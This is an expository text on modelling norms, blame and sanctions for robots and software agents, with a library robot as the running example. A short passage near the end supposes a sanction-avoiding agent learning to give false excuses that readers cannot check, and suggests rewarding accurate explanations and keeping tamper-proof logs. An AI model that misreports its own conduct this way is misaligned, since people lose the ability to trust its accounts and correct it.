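| A penalty with no explanation | +0.33 |
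| A penalty with a message that the act broke a norm | +0.99 |
| Someone stating the norm | +0.99 |

An unpunished violation counts twice as much as an act of compliance, so the two cancel out when a third of the neighbours violate the norm unpunished and the rest comply. An explained penalty counts three times as much as an unexplained one, because it shows people which norm is in force as well as punishing the violator.

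Villatoro and colleagues took the values from Cialdini and colleagues' work on littering and checked them in a later study with people. But the littering experiments involved no penalties, so the exact figures are best treated as assumptions.

The agent internalises a norm when its salience reaches 1 and the agent has come to the same decision at least ten times in a row. It then stops calculating and obeys the norm. It abandons the norm only if salience falls to 0 and a rival norm for the same situation becomes more salient. An emergency can temporarily override the norm if the designer has given that emergency a higher salience.

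The researchers describe this as the shallowest of three levels of internalisation. At the next level, an agent no longer needs the norm as a reason, like someone who gave up meat on principle and has come to dislike the taste. At the deepest level, the behaviour is automatic, like braking at a red light. But the simulated agents already seem close to the automatic level, because they execute an internalised norm without evaluating it. A shortcut worth 4,000 points would change their behaviour no more than one worth 4, whereas a large enough gain can outweigh a human's intrinsic motivation.

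Villatoro and colleagues tested the architecture in a simulated market for web services with 50 agents. An agent that shares its service is busy for a while and can't look for the services it needs, so each agent does best by taking services and never sharing. If everyone does this, nobody gets anything. Agents could follow one of two norms: always share when asked, or share only when they can still provide high quality. They could also punish violators, which reduced the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 4. Each simulation ran for 20,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the results of 25 runs.

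The agents changed norms when conditions changed. With unlimited capacity, they internalised the norm of always sharing. After step 2,000, each service could handle only three clients well, and the agents switched to sharing only at high quality. They switched back when customers stopped caring about quality, and switched again when quality mattered once more. When capacity was limited from the beginning and customers wanted high quality, the agents that internalised the appropriate norm generally remained a minority, because a high-quality service complied with both norms and so kept the norm of always sharing salient.

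The researchers also mixed these internalisers with self-interested agents that learned by trial and error which actions benefited them. The number of successful transactions rose in proportion to the number of internalisers. The self-interested agents took services but didn't share their own.

It's unclear whether internalisation caused the improvement, because the two types of agent also differed in how they enforced norms. The self-interested agents never punished anybody, since they would lose a point by doing so. The internalisers ignored that loss when deciding whether to punish. A better comparison would have included agents that recognised and enforced norms as the internalisers did but never internalised them. The researchers also acknowledge that their experiments don't show that internalisation saves computing time, which was one of their reasons for including it.

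Two other results matter for design. If no agent knew the norms at the start, none ever recognised them, but the process could begin if 10% of the population knew them. Agents that broke a norm in an emergency also weakened it, because onlookers counted this as an unpunished violation. If emergencies were frequent, the agents stopped treating the norm as internalised and went back to calculating whether to comply. A robot that shouts warnings every day might likewise teach other robots that nobody minds shouting, unless they can recognise an exception.

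### Evidence that people comply for its own sake

Whether a designer should imitate intrinsic motivation depends partly on whether people have it. Kelly describes a driver who loves speed but keeps to a 55 mph limit to avoid a ticket. If the limit rises to 80, or she reaches a stretch she knows has no police, she speeds up. Someone who had internalised the limit would be less affected by the absence of police.

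Anonymous one-shot games allow a cleaner version of this test. Two strangers play a game with the same structure as the one about phone calls, but for money. They never meet or learn each other's identity, so neither can punish the other later or earn a reputation. A player who cares only about money should defect, yet many people cooperate. Defenders of intrinsic motivation infer that these players value compliance itself.

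Several explanations for cooperation are selfish or partly selfish. Some players may misunderstand the payoffs. Others may doubt that the game is anonymous or played only once. Suppose cooperating means giving up 2 points, and there is a 10% chance that the players will deal with each other again in a relationship worth 30 points to someone who cooperated. Cooperating then brings an average future gain of 3 points, which is more than the 2 points given up.

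In a 2011 paper that Morris and Cushman cite, Delton and colleagues argue that evolution under this kind of uncertainty can explain generosity in one-shot encounters. Their argument explains why people might have evolved to be generous, but such people could still be generous for its own sake, without calculating anything.

Habit is a more serious rival explanation. Cooperation usually benefits people in everyday life, so they may keep cooperating out of habit in the laboratory, where it doesn't. If so, they might cooperate more when they have to decide quickly. Morris and Cushman discuss experiments that found this, but they regard the interpretation as open, because time pressure could make people kinder in general instead of more obedient to norms. However, people under time pressure are also more willing to retaliate when treated badly, which counts against the kindness explanation. In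 one study, researchers tried to instil a norm of competition and found that time pressure still increased cooperation. But their attempt changed players' contributions by only about one cent out of forty, so it probably failed.

A player can also cooperate without following a norm. Bicchieri and Sontuoso warn against confusing social norms with social preferences, such as a stable dislike of unequal outcomes. A player with such a preference would share money even if no norm required it. Morris and Cushman say the ideal experiment would vary both the presence of a norm and the factor under study, such as time pressure, but that researchers have often not run it.

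The games are therefore fairly good evidence that people don't comply only out of calculated fear, but much weaker evidence that their remaining motive is to follow norms as such. An engineer can test a robot more directly by setting the chance of detection to zero and watching what it does. The robot has to believe that the chance is zero, or the test will measure only its caution.

### The felt pressure of a norm

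A common complaint about all these models is that they leave out how it feels to be under a norm. People feel uneasy before breaking one and guilty afterwards, but the models use a number such as 3 or 5 in place of these feelings.

Psychologists don't agree on what the human feeling consists of. Kelly distinguishes four views:

- Norms borrow their force from basic emotions such as anger, disgust and shame.
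- They draw on a wider range of sources, which may include desires and the urge to imitate.
- Both norms and emotions are built from something simpler, a general capacity for feeling good or bad.
- People have a basic motive specific to norms, which doesn't derive from anything else.

Kelly doesn't choose between them but notes that nobody has yet made a convincing case for the last. Which view is correct would affect behaviour. On the first view, for example, a person angered by a violation will tend to be agitated and confrontational, while a person disgusted by it would presumably keep their distance. A single weight in a utility function can't represent that difference.

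Some of the models include a substitute for feeling. In the 2015 version of Bicchieri's function, the penalty is an emotion that a person anticipates. Villatoro and colleagues describe internalised norms as ones that people enforce on themselves through guilt and pride, although their simulated agents only skip a calculation. Constant and colleagues track the car's confidence in its plan, which rises sharply when a siren resolves its uncertainty, and they compare this rise to relief or conviction in people. They add that it is unclear whether the signal tracks anything like emotion in a machine. They also suggest showing the car's confidence to other drivers with a coloured light on its roof.

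Part of the complaint concerns what an agent does after a violation. Guilt often leads people to apologise or repair the damage. A robot that has lost 5 points for its shortcut has no further reason to respond to the violation, so it continues its rounds unless its designer has given it a separate duty to apologise.

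## Detecting violations and assigning blame

When a phone rings in the silent reading room, its owner might have forgotten to silence it or left it on to annoy people. To respond sensibly, the library robot needs to distinguish between noticing that someone broke a norm, judging that the act was wrong, and blaming a person for it.

### Three separate judgments

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, distinguish judgments about events, such as "the phone broke the rule about quiet", from judgments about agents, such as "its owner is to blame". Wrongness is a judgment about an action, usually an intentional one. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, found that only one of 100 randomly chosen uses of "morally wrong" in a large collection of American English referred to arguably unintentional behaviour.

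These judgments can come apart in a library:

| What happened | Norm about quiet broken? | Act wrong? | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader plays loud music to annoy the others | Yes | Yes | High |
| A reader's phone rings because she forgot to silence it | Yes | Hardly, since she did nothing on purpose | Some |
| A reader shouts because a shelf is about to fall on someone | Yes | Probably not | Little or none |
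| A reader tries to set off the fire alarm as a prank, but it doesn't work | No | Yes | Considerable |

The failed prank fits a pattern that Malle reports from several experiments. When researchers varied an agent's intention and the outcome independently, people judged accidents least harshly, failed attempts more harshly, and successful intentional violations most harshly.

Detection is the simplest of the three judgments. Malle and colleagues cite studies in which psychopaths, who don't care much about norms, could still recognise violations and tell moral ones from breaches of convention. A robot that spots violations well might therefore be poor at everything that should follow.

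The evidence that people separate "forbidden" from "wrong" is less consistent. Malle describes a study about a runaway trolley that will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards one person. Of the participants who judged whether diverting it was permissible, 65% said yes. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of a second group should have called diverting it wrong, but 49% did. In other studies, people gave acts similar ratings whether they were asked about wrongness, permissibility or blame. Malle suspects that these studies missed a real difference because they used rating scales and asked about acts the agent had already performed.

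Judgments of blame also depend more on results than judgments of wrongness do. Cushman (2008) reports that people judge wrongness mainly by what the agent believed and wanted, but when they assign blame, they also consider what happened. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, likewise report that the weight people give to mental states varies with the type of judgment.

A robot that merges the three outputs can draw the wrong conclusion from what it observes. Villatoro and colleagues' simulated agents did this when they took justified violations in emergencies as signs that a norm was weakening.

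### The path model of blame

Malle and colleagues propose that people reach a judgment of blame by answering a series of questions, where each answer determines which question comes next. They call this the path model of blame:

1. Did something happen that broke a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it?
3. Did the agent do so intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons, and do they justify the act?
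5. If not, should the agent have prevented the event?
6. If the agent should have prevented it, could the agent have done so?

If thunder disturbs the readers, nobody is to blame because no agent caused the noise. To be blamed, an agent must also be able to understand norms and adjust to them. A crying baby can't do this, so people don't blame it for the noise.

They may blame the baby's father, though, if he goes on reading. *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012), which presents an earlier version of the model, explains that people treat a failure to act as a kind of cause. Its example is a dog owner who lets a pit bull roam around a park, where it bites a child.

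The third question has the most effect on what an observer needs to find out next. If a reader deliberately plays music, a wish to help others or a belief that she is in danger tends to reduce the blame, while selfishness or revenge tends to increase it. Which reasons count as justifications depends partly on the community's norms, so a robot has to consult its norm store again at this stage.

If a phone rings by accident, its owner had no reasons for the robot to examine. The robot has to consider whether she had a duty to silence the phone, which a notice at the door would establish, and whether she could have foreseen and prevented the noise. If she had silenced the phone and a fault turned the sound back on, she deserves little or no blame.

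Malle and colleagues put duty before ability because an observer usually needs less information to establish a duty, and often needs to know only the person's role. But ability sometimes affects duty. For example, a reader who knows her phone has this fault has a stronger duty to switch it off completely.

Many studies show that people blame intentional violations more than unintentional ones, but direct evidence about duty is sparse because most experimenters describe agents who obviously had a duty. In one exception, Hamilton reported in 1986 that people assign more blame to those in higher positions, who have stronger duties to prevent harm.

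At each step in the model, the observer gathers information about a question and settles on an answer once it seems probable enough. Suppose the robot must be 90% sure before it concludes that a particular person caused a noise. Two readers are sitting near the ringing phone, and the direction of the sound makes it 60% likely that the phone belongs to the one on the left, so the robot should wait to see who reaches for a bag.

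To judge intention, the robot also has to infer mental states from behaviour. Gerstenberg and colleagues (2018) describe a common assumption behind such inferences, that people choose the most efficient way to reach their goals, given their beliefs and abilities. A reader who crosses the room to turn up a radio probably wants it louder, but one who knocks the volume dial with an elbow while reaching for a pen probably doesn't.

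People don't always work through every question when assigning blame. When they hear that a man "forgot his wife's birthday", they understand at once that he didn't mean to and that he had a duty to remember. They may also start with fixed assumptions about a person or group, which save time but can easily be unfair. If a robot assumes that teenagers always make noise on purpose, it will misjudge a teenager whose phone rings by accident.

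### Testing the order

In *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame*, Guglielmo and Malle (2017) ran three studies to test whether people seek information in the predicted order. The studies used two methods that Malle and colleagues had described earlier. In both, people read short accounts of norm violations and could find out more before deciding who or what was to blame.

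With the first method, researchers offered participants particular kinds of information, which they could accept or refuse. With the second, participants asked whatever they liked, and the researchers sorted the questions into categories. In both cases, people who knew only that something bad had happened mostly wanted to know what had caused it. Once they knew that an agent had caused it, they wanted to know whether the agent had meant to, and if so, why. They were also quickest to accept the information that the model predicted they would want. The pattern held when they had only two seconds to respond to each offer.

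The results for accidents were less clear-cut. People often asked whether the agent could have prevented the event, but they also asked about background details and whether anyone else was involved.

A second set of experiments, by Monroe and Malle, tested the split between intentional and unintentional acts. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident. After judging how much he was to blame, they learned either his reasons, which implied that he had acted on purpose, or whether he could have prevented the injury. Only the reasons required them to reverse their answer about intention, and as the model predicts, they took longer to revise their judgment of blame in that case. A follow-up made such reversals far more common than the alternative, and people were still slower, so surprise doesn't seem to explain the delay.

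These experiments are good evidence that people distinguish the kinds of information in the model. The order is less of a discovery, because some of it follows from what the words mean. For example, it makes no sense to ask for a person's reasons before knowing that a person was involved. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that the order starts as a relation between concepts, and they expect people to depart from it when they already have some of the information.

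### Does the wish to blame come first?

Malle and colleagues call the path model a "blame-late" model because blame comes after judgments about causes and mental states. In "blame-early" models, people are first inclined to blame somebody, and this inclination affects those judgments.

The main rival of this kind is the culpable control model, which Alicke (2000) presents in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*. According to Alicke, people react spontaneously to a harmful event and the people involved in it, and a negative reaction leads them to review the evidence in a way that favours blame. For example, when a visitor's phone rings in a library, a librarian who dislikes him feels that he is at fault, and then exaggerates how easily he could have silenced it.

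The experiments on order don't rule this out. The librarian might ask who caused the noise, whether he meant it and whether he could have prevented it, in the order that Guglielmo and Malle found, and still be looking for answers that justify blaming him. To tell the two views apart, researchers need to know how people interpret the answers as well as which questions they ask.

Reaction times don't settle the matter either. Malle estimates that people evaluate an event as good or bad within 300 to 600 milliseconds, judge wrongness in about 800 and assign blame in about 1,600. But the fastest figures come from measurements of brain activity, and people take about 1,600 milliseconds to *report* that something is bad, about as long as they take to report blame. Alicke, too, would predict an early negative reaction.

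Malle replies mainly that the evidence for Alicke's model is indirect. Experimenters typically vary how badly an event turned out, or how likeable the agent is, and find that judgments of blame change too. Outcomes tend to have a weak effect. Information about character can also affect blame legitimately, since a visitor's reputation for carelessness is some evidence that he was careless this time. Malle suggests that a better test would measure people's first reactions separately from blame, then track how their judgments about causes and intentions develop and how accurate those judgments are.

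Other critics accept much of the path model but question its direction:

- Knobe, in *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, argues that moral judgments can influence people's intuitions about what somebody intended or caused. If so, an observer's answer to the third question may depend partly on how bad the event seems.
- *A Theory of Blame* also drew a reply, *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, which proposes that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other repeatedly, as people imagine what could have happened instead.
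- Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, suggest that victim blaming may be an exception to standard models, which are about blaming the person who broke the norm.

Malle and colleagues' model can accommodate some of this. They cite a study in which people who focused on what a rape victim could have done differently were more likely to think she could have prevented the attack, and so to blame her. That fits the model's sixth question. But if bias can enter through any of the answers, biased blame is compatible with the model, and it becomes harder to say what evidence would count against the model.

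In *Moral judgment as information processing*, Guglielmo (2015) distinguishes the information that guides moral judgments from the psychological processes that produce them. The path model seems stronger on the information, but Alicke could still be right about some of the processes.

A robot can follow the path model whether or not people do, so designers don't have to wait for psychologists to settle the question. But a robot that learns whom to blame by imitating people's judgments will probably pick up their biases.

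### Inferring responsibility from orders and coercion

Some earlier programs for judging blame dealt with events involving several people. *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions* (Mao and Gratch, 2012) presents a general model that infers who deserves credit or blame from causal knowledge and observations of what people do and say to one another. Mao and Gratch based the model on attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. In Kelly Shaver's influential version of the theory, an observer considers who caused an event, whether that person foresaw and intended it, and whether they had a choice.

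Suppose the head librarian tells a junior assistant to drill a hole in the reading room wall during opening hours, and threatens to fire him if he refuses. The assistant causes the noise and knows it will disturb people. A program that assigned blame based only on causation and knowledge would hold him fully responsible. One that also accounts for coercion can assign much of the responsibility to the head librarian.

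Mao and Gratch found that their model's inferences were consistent with most people's judgments. This agreement is useful for a robot that has to predict whom others will blame, but it is weaker evidence that the model's verdicts are fair, because most people could share the same mistake.

Malle and colleagues avoid the word "responsibility", which they call "hopelessly equivocal". It can mean that someone caused an event, had a duty to prevent it or deserves blame for it. The assistant is responsible in the sense that it caused the event, but much less so in the sense of deserving blame.

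### A degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a way to calculate how blameworthy an action is for a particular outcome. They compare the action a with an alternative a′. The first step is to find how much more likely a made the bad outcome φ:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

Here Pr is the probability before the agent acts. If the alternative was at least as likely to lead to the outcome, δ is zero. The second step reduces the blame if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

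db(a, a′, φ) = δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

The function c gives the expected cost of each action, which might include effort, time or danger. N is larger than the cost of any available action. The degree of blameworthiness for a is the highest value of db across all alternatives, and it lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the library robot pushes a heavy book trolley down a narrow aisle beside a leaning shelf, with a probability of 0.8 that books will fall on a reader. Taking another aisle would have reduced this to 0.2, at an extra cost of 5, and the designer has set N to 20. Then

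δ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

db = 0.6 × (20 − 5) / 20 = 0.45

If the robot could also have asked a librarian to steady the shelf, removing the danger at an extra cost of 6, the value for that alternative is 0.8 × 14/20 = 0.56. This is higher than 0.45, so it becomes the robot's degree of blameworthiness. If asking for help had an extra cost of 12, the value would be 0.32, and the degree of blameworthiness would remain 0.45.

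The choice of N strongly affects the result. In the example with two aisles, raising N from 10 to 100 raises the result from 0.30 to 0.57. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that N reflects how much weight we want to give costs and that it will vary with the situation. Two observers who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about the result.

The cost term can also represent coercion. A threat of dismissal raises the cost of refusing to drill, so it lowers the assistant's blameworthiness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a more extreme case, in which Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Doing nothing made Tom's death certain, so δ is 1, but with a suitable N, Bob's blameworthiness is close to zero.

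### What the formula leaves out

The robot's score is 0.45 whether or not any books fall, because the formula uses only the probabilities from before the robot acts. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner intend this, and use a separate definition for whether an action actually caused an outcome. But people tend to assign more blame when harm occurs, so the score alone won't predict how angry the readers will be.

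The formula also leaves out intention, which has its own definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it wouldn't have acted had the action not affected that outcome. The robot would have pushed its trolley down the aisle even if this had no effect on the books, so it didn't intend them to fall.

That simple test fails when an agent has two sufficient motives. Suppose a visitor plays music to annoy two rivals, and annoying either of them would be reason enough. He would still play it if it annoyed only the first rival, or only the second, so the test wrongly implies that he intended to annoy neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were going to happen anyway. Here that set includes annoying both rivals, so their test correctly implies that he intended to annoy both.

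Because the formula compares probabilities, it can give a score of zero to someone with bad intentions. If a visitor deliberately sets off an alarm that was certain to go off a second later, δ is zero, though many people would still want to blame the visitor. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this kind of result, and point out that an agent can rarely be certain that something would have happened anyway.

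The formula also leaves out duty, the fifth question in the path model. A reader who could have steadied the shelf as easily as the librarian on duty would get the same score as the librarian. A designer would have to add a rule about whose job it was to steady the shelf.

Blame is harder to assign when the agent is ignorant. Suppose the robot ignored a maintenance notice about the shelf and believed that both aisles were equally safe. If δ is calculated from the robot's own probabilities, it is zero and the robot is blameless. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reject this use of the formula. For a doctor who prescribed a harmful drug without reading the warnings, they recommend using the probabilities he *should* have had. If we use the probabilities the robot would have had after reading the notice, its score is 0.45 again.

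This lets the formula cover ignorance that is the agent's own fault, but someone first has to decide how much the agent should have known. A robot can't read every document in the building before it moves. The designer could apply the formula to the earlier decision to ignore the notice, but that would require probabilities for what the notice contained, and the robot might have been careless about those too.

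Blame is also hard to assign within groups. Suppose twenty readers are whispering, and together they are loud enough to disturb everyone. If each justifiably believes that the others will carry on, stopping alone would make almost no difference, so each reader's blame score is near zero. Yet the group's score is near 1, because together they could have kept the room quiet. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same problem among fishermen who exhaust a stock of fish, and leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

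They think an earlier measure by Chockler and Halpern may help. It gives each person a responsibility of 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other people who would have had to act differently for that person's choice to be decisive. In a vote of 6 to 5, each member of the majority has a responsibility of 1. In a vote of 11 to 0, five others would have had to switch sides first, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

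### Answering blame

The library robot will sometimes be the one at fault. When a reader complains about its noise, it needs more than a record of how many decibels it produced. Each question in the path model suggests a possible answer, and the robot needs different information to give each one honestly:

| Answer | What it claims | What the robot must have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | The robot didn't cause the noise | Its movements and sounds |
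| Justification | It had a good reason | Its goal and the norms that were active |
| Excuse about duty | Preventing the noise wasn't its job | The tasks assigned to it |
| Excuse about ability | It couldn't have foreseen or prevented the noise | What its sensors detected and which options it had |
| Apology | It was at fault | A better option, and a way to choose it next time |

The robot must first be able to report which norm it broke. This is fairly easy if it has written rules and logs which ones were active. If its norms are in learned weights, its explanation may be unreliable, but a designer could have the robot record its observations and options each time it acts, so that a librarian can check the explanation against this record.

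A true explanation may not justify the act. "I was late on my rounds" might be why the robot drove noisily through the reading room, but the people reading there are unlikely to accept it. According to Malle, a justification reduces blame from others only if the community finds it acceptable, usually because it upholds an important norm or has credible benefits for others. They would probably accept "A shelf was about to fall on someone." To choose a justification, the robot therefore has to weigh the norm it broke against the one it followed, according to the community's priorities.

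A robot also can't assume that people will accept the same justification from a machine as from a person. Malle describes studies in which people judged humans and machines that faced the same moral dilemma. People agreed about what each should do, but blamed humans and machines differently because they accepted different justifications from each. Whether a machine can deserve blame is a separate question.

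If the robot has no justification or excuse, it should apologise. This duty is narrower than the one in Chisholm's puzzle, which applied after any noise. A robot that shouted to save a reader isn't at fault, but it might still acknowledge the disturbance. Malle and colleagues suspect that even a fully justified violation can leave observers slightly uneasy.

An apology also implies that the robot will try to behave differently. If it says sorry every afternoon and takes the same noisy route the next day, readers will soon stop believing it. The apology therefore needs to change the robot's planning, for example by making it less likely to choose that route during opening hours.

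Voiklis and Malle, in a chapter on how people enforce norms, explain that a person who is blamed has to infer what the blamer wants, what the blamer knows and what sanctions the blamer can impose. The person then decides whether to admit or deny the violation and whether to change their behaviour. A robot needs some of the same skill to tell a request for an explanation from a demand that it stop.

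The ability to explain violations is risky in an agent whose only goal is to avoid sanctions. Such an agent would learn to give whichever explanation reduced sanctions most, including a false excuse whenever the reader couldn't check it. Designers should therefore reward accurate explanations even when they lead to more blame, and store the agent's log where the agent can't edit it.

The same standards apply when the robot blames somebody else. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* describes how communities expect people to support blame with evidence, because blame can harm everyone involved. Before the robot accuses a reader of leaving her phone on, it should be able to say why it thinks the phone is hers and why she could have silenced it. The robot's own record may also matter. *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame* (2025) reports that people who admit their own past wrongdoing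 regain a little of their standing to criticise others, so a robot with noisy wheels might benefit from admitting its own noise before it criticises a reader's.

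## How sanctions arise and keep a norm in force

A reader who decides that someone is at fault for a ringing phone still has to choose whether to object. A glare or a quiet word interrupts her own reading and may start an argument. If it works, everybody in the room benefits, including the readers who stayed silent. Each of them would prefer somebody else to object, and if they all wait, the phone keeps ringing. Economists call this a second-order free-rider problem because the silent readers take advantage of other people's willingness to complain, much as the phone's owner takes advantage of their quiet.

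### Paying to punish strangers

The best-known evidence that people punish anyway is an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. They put 240 people into groups of four and gave each person 20 units of money per round, to keep or to invest in a group project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so the group gained 0.6 from it while the investor lost 0.6. These are the earnings when people invest everything or nothing:

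| Who invests | Each investor earns | Each non-investor earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 20 |
| All four | 32 | – |
| Three of the four | 24 | 44 |

In half of the rounds, the members could then see what the others had invested and pay to punish them. Each unit a person spent on punishment took 3 units from the target. The players stayed anonymous, and the groups changed after every round so that nobody met the same person twice.

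Someone who invests nothing while the others invest everything earns 44 units, 12 more than if he had invested everything too. Cancelling that gain takes 4 units of punishment. If one investor pays for all of it, her earnings fall from 24 to 20, the amount she would have had if nobody had invested. If the punishment leads the free rider to invest everything in the next round, his three new partners each gain 8 units. The punisher gains nothing from this, because she is never grouped with him again. Elster (2005) points out that punishers in such experiments can't benefit from the later cooperation they bring about, but third parties can. This is why Fehr and Gächter called it altruistic punishment.

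Even so, 84.3% of the participants punished at least once, and they usually punished people who had invested little. Cooperation flourished when people could punish and broke down when they couldn't.

The experiment is strong evidence that people will pay to punish without any prospect of a material return. It rules out the idea that they punished only to make future partners treat them better. But "altruistic" describes the effect of the punishment, and the motive may have been different. Fehr and Gächter concluded that the immediate cause was anger at free riders, and an angry person may simply want to hurt someone. A punisher may also dislike earning 24 when somebody else has 44. Each unit she spends takes 3 from him, which narrows the gap by 2, whether or not she thinks he broke a norm. Or she may punish out of habit, because in daily life she usually meets the same people again.

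*Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* describes a related experiment in which participants didn't find out during the game whether anyone had punished them. People punished anyway, so it is less likely that they were trying to teach the offender a lesson. Contributions also held up, apparently because people expected punishment without seeing any. A community may therefore need few sanctions, as long as its members believe that violations will be punished.

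Sripada and Stich would attribute this behaviour to the punitive motivation in their model. Heyes thinks simpler emotions explain much of it, and cites research in which unrelated videos made people happy or angry. The happy people gave away more money and punished less. If an unrelated video can change how much people punish, some of their willingness to punish isn't specifically about norms.

Culture also affects how readily people punish. Jarrett (2006), in *Was altruism borne out of a universal willingness to punish?*, reports on games for real money that Joseph Henrich's team ran in several societies. Willingness to punish varied a great deal, but in every society people were more likely to punish less equal sharing. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) examined how people learn their society's informal rules about enforcement by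 watching others. Willingness to punish therefore seems widespread, while its strength and targets depend partly on what people see around them.

### Punishing those who let it pass

Willingness to punish seems hard to sustain, because anyone who doesn't punish saves the effort. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that communities sustain it with a metanorm, a norm of punishing people who fail to punish violations, and he tested the idea in a simulation. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt his programs and ran them for much longer.

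Each of Axelrod's 20 agents inherits two traits, boldness and vengefulness. In every round, each agent gets one opportunity to break the norm, with a randomly set chance that any given onlooker will see it. The agent breaks the norm if that chance is no higher than its boldness. Vengefulness is the probability that an agent punishes a violation it sees. An agent that breaks the norm gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. An agent that punishes a violation loses 2 points, and the offender loses 9. After four rounds, the most successful agents leave two copies of themselves and the least successful leave none, with occasional mutations.

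Without a metanorm, vengeful agents lower their own scores by punishing others for everyone's benefit, so they tend to leave fewer copies. As vengefulness declines, bolder agents start to do better. Axelrod ran this version only five times, for 100 generations each, and got three quite different outcomes. He nevertheless concluded that the norm would usually collapse, and Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs.

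Axelrod then let agents punish anyone they saw ignoring a violation, which again lowered the punisher's payoff by 2 and the target's by 9. The norm took hold in all five runs. A single trait controlled both kinds of punishment, so any agent that punished offenders also punished agents that let offenders go unpunished. This avoided the need for an endless series of further norms, each enforcing the one before. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link, because agents that obeyed the norm but left enforcement to others would do better.

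Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorm version 1,000 times for a million generations each. The norm was nearly always in force after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed, even with the link.

The payoffs show why. Suppose every agent is fully vengeful. An offender gains 3 while each of the others loses 1, which puts it 4 points ahead. The 19 onlookers each punish it if they notice, for an expected loss of 19 × 9 × S = 171S, and each of them expects to spend 2S on doing so. Since agents reproduce according to how they score relative to one another, breaking the norm pays only if

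4 − 169S > 0

which means that S must be below 4/169, or about 2.4%. The only violations left are ones that hardly anybody could see.

Suppose an agent sees one of these violations, for which S is 1%. Punishing the offender would lower the agent's score by 2. If it looks away, each of the 18 others has a 1% chance of noticing, so its expected penalty is 18 × 0.01 × 9 = 1.62, which is less than 2. Lenient agents therefore spread, which makes leniency even safer, and eventually boldness raises an agent's score again. The norm can also collapse more slowly. While no agent breaks it, vengefulness has no effect on anyone's score, so it can drift at random and may be very low by the time the next violation occurs.

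Galan and Izquierdo also varied the payoffs, because they thought it unrealistic that agents punished leniency as harshly as the offence. People may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting, but seldom at those who fail to complain about it. When they divided by ten both the points an agent loses by punishing leniency and the points the lenient agent loses, the norm collapsed quickly. This follows from the payoffs, because even when S is 2.4%, the expected penalty for looking away is only about 0.4 points, far less than the 2 points an agent loses by punishing the offence.

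Raising the reward for a violation from 3 to 10 had the opposite effect, and the norm held in almost all runs. Agents then took bigger risks, up to a 6.5% chance of being seen by each onlooker, which made it easier to catch agents that let an offence pass. In this model, a norm lasts longer if some agents keep violating it.

The outcome also depended on how the program copied successful agents. When it repeatedly picked two agents at random and copied the one with more points, a method as plausible as Axelrod's, the norm collapsed quickly. Metanorms can support enforcement, but this model gives a designer little reason to rely on them.

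### A shared rule for selfish punishers

Axelrod's agents all know what counts as a violation, but real punishers often disagree about it. Hadfield and Weingast (2011) make this disagreement central in *What is Law?*. They ask when purely self-interested people would punish a wrong done to somebody else. The people in their model don't value punishing for its own sake. Hadfield and Weingast also exclude strategies of punishing people who fail to punish, because they find it hard to give an independent reason why anyone would follow one.

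The model has two buyers and one seller, who deal with each other indefinitely. Suppose two libraries each buy a box of books from the same dealer every month and pay in advance. The price P is 10, supplying a proper box costs the dealer c = 6, and a proper box is worth V = 20 to the library. Each month there is a one in four chance that the dealer can get away with sending a library a worthless box, which saves the full 6. Money next month is worth δ = 0.9 times as much as the same amount this month. The libraries cannot appeal to a court, but a library can refuse to buy for a month.

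A boycott by one library costs the dealer a profit of 4 next month, worth 3.6 now. That is less than the 6 saved by cheating, so it deters nobody. A boycott by both costs 7.2 and does deter. In general, it takes both buyers when

δP / (1 + δ) < c < 2δP / (1 + 2δ)

The libraries can't easily coordinate, because each has its own idea of a bad delivery. One may care about late boxes and the other about damaged covers, and neither can predict the other's judgment. They need a third party whose classification of deliveries both can consult. This could be a merchants' guild, the village elders or a judge, and it doesn't need any power to punish.

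Suppose a dealer makes a delivery to library A that the guild condemns under its rules. Library A boycotts the dealer for two months and announces that it is following the guild. Library B joins the boycott in the second month. From then on, the dealer expects both libraries to boycott it for anything the guild condemns, so it avoids such conduct.

Without this order, a library earns 0.75 × 20 − 10 = 5 a month on average. If the guild's rules cover 60% of the deliveries a library would object to, its chance of a bad box falls from 25% to 10%, and it earns 8. So B gives up 5 once to gain 3 in every later month. By the same calculation, B would join even if the rules covered only a little over 11% of the deliveries it objects to. A has to boycott for longer and can't be sure that B will follow. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will, it needs the rules to cover at least 47%.

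If the dealer later cheats B, A gains more by keeping its side of the arrangement and boycotting than by continuing to buy. If A continues to buy, B infers that the guild's rules no longer suit A and stops boycotting for good. A then earns 5 a month from now on, worth 50 today. If A boycotts, it earns nothing this month and 8 in every later month, worth 72 today. A punishes the wrong done to B because doing so shows that A still supports the arrangement.

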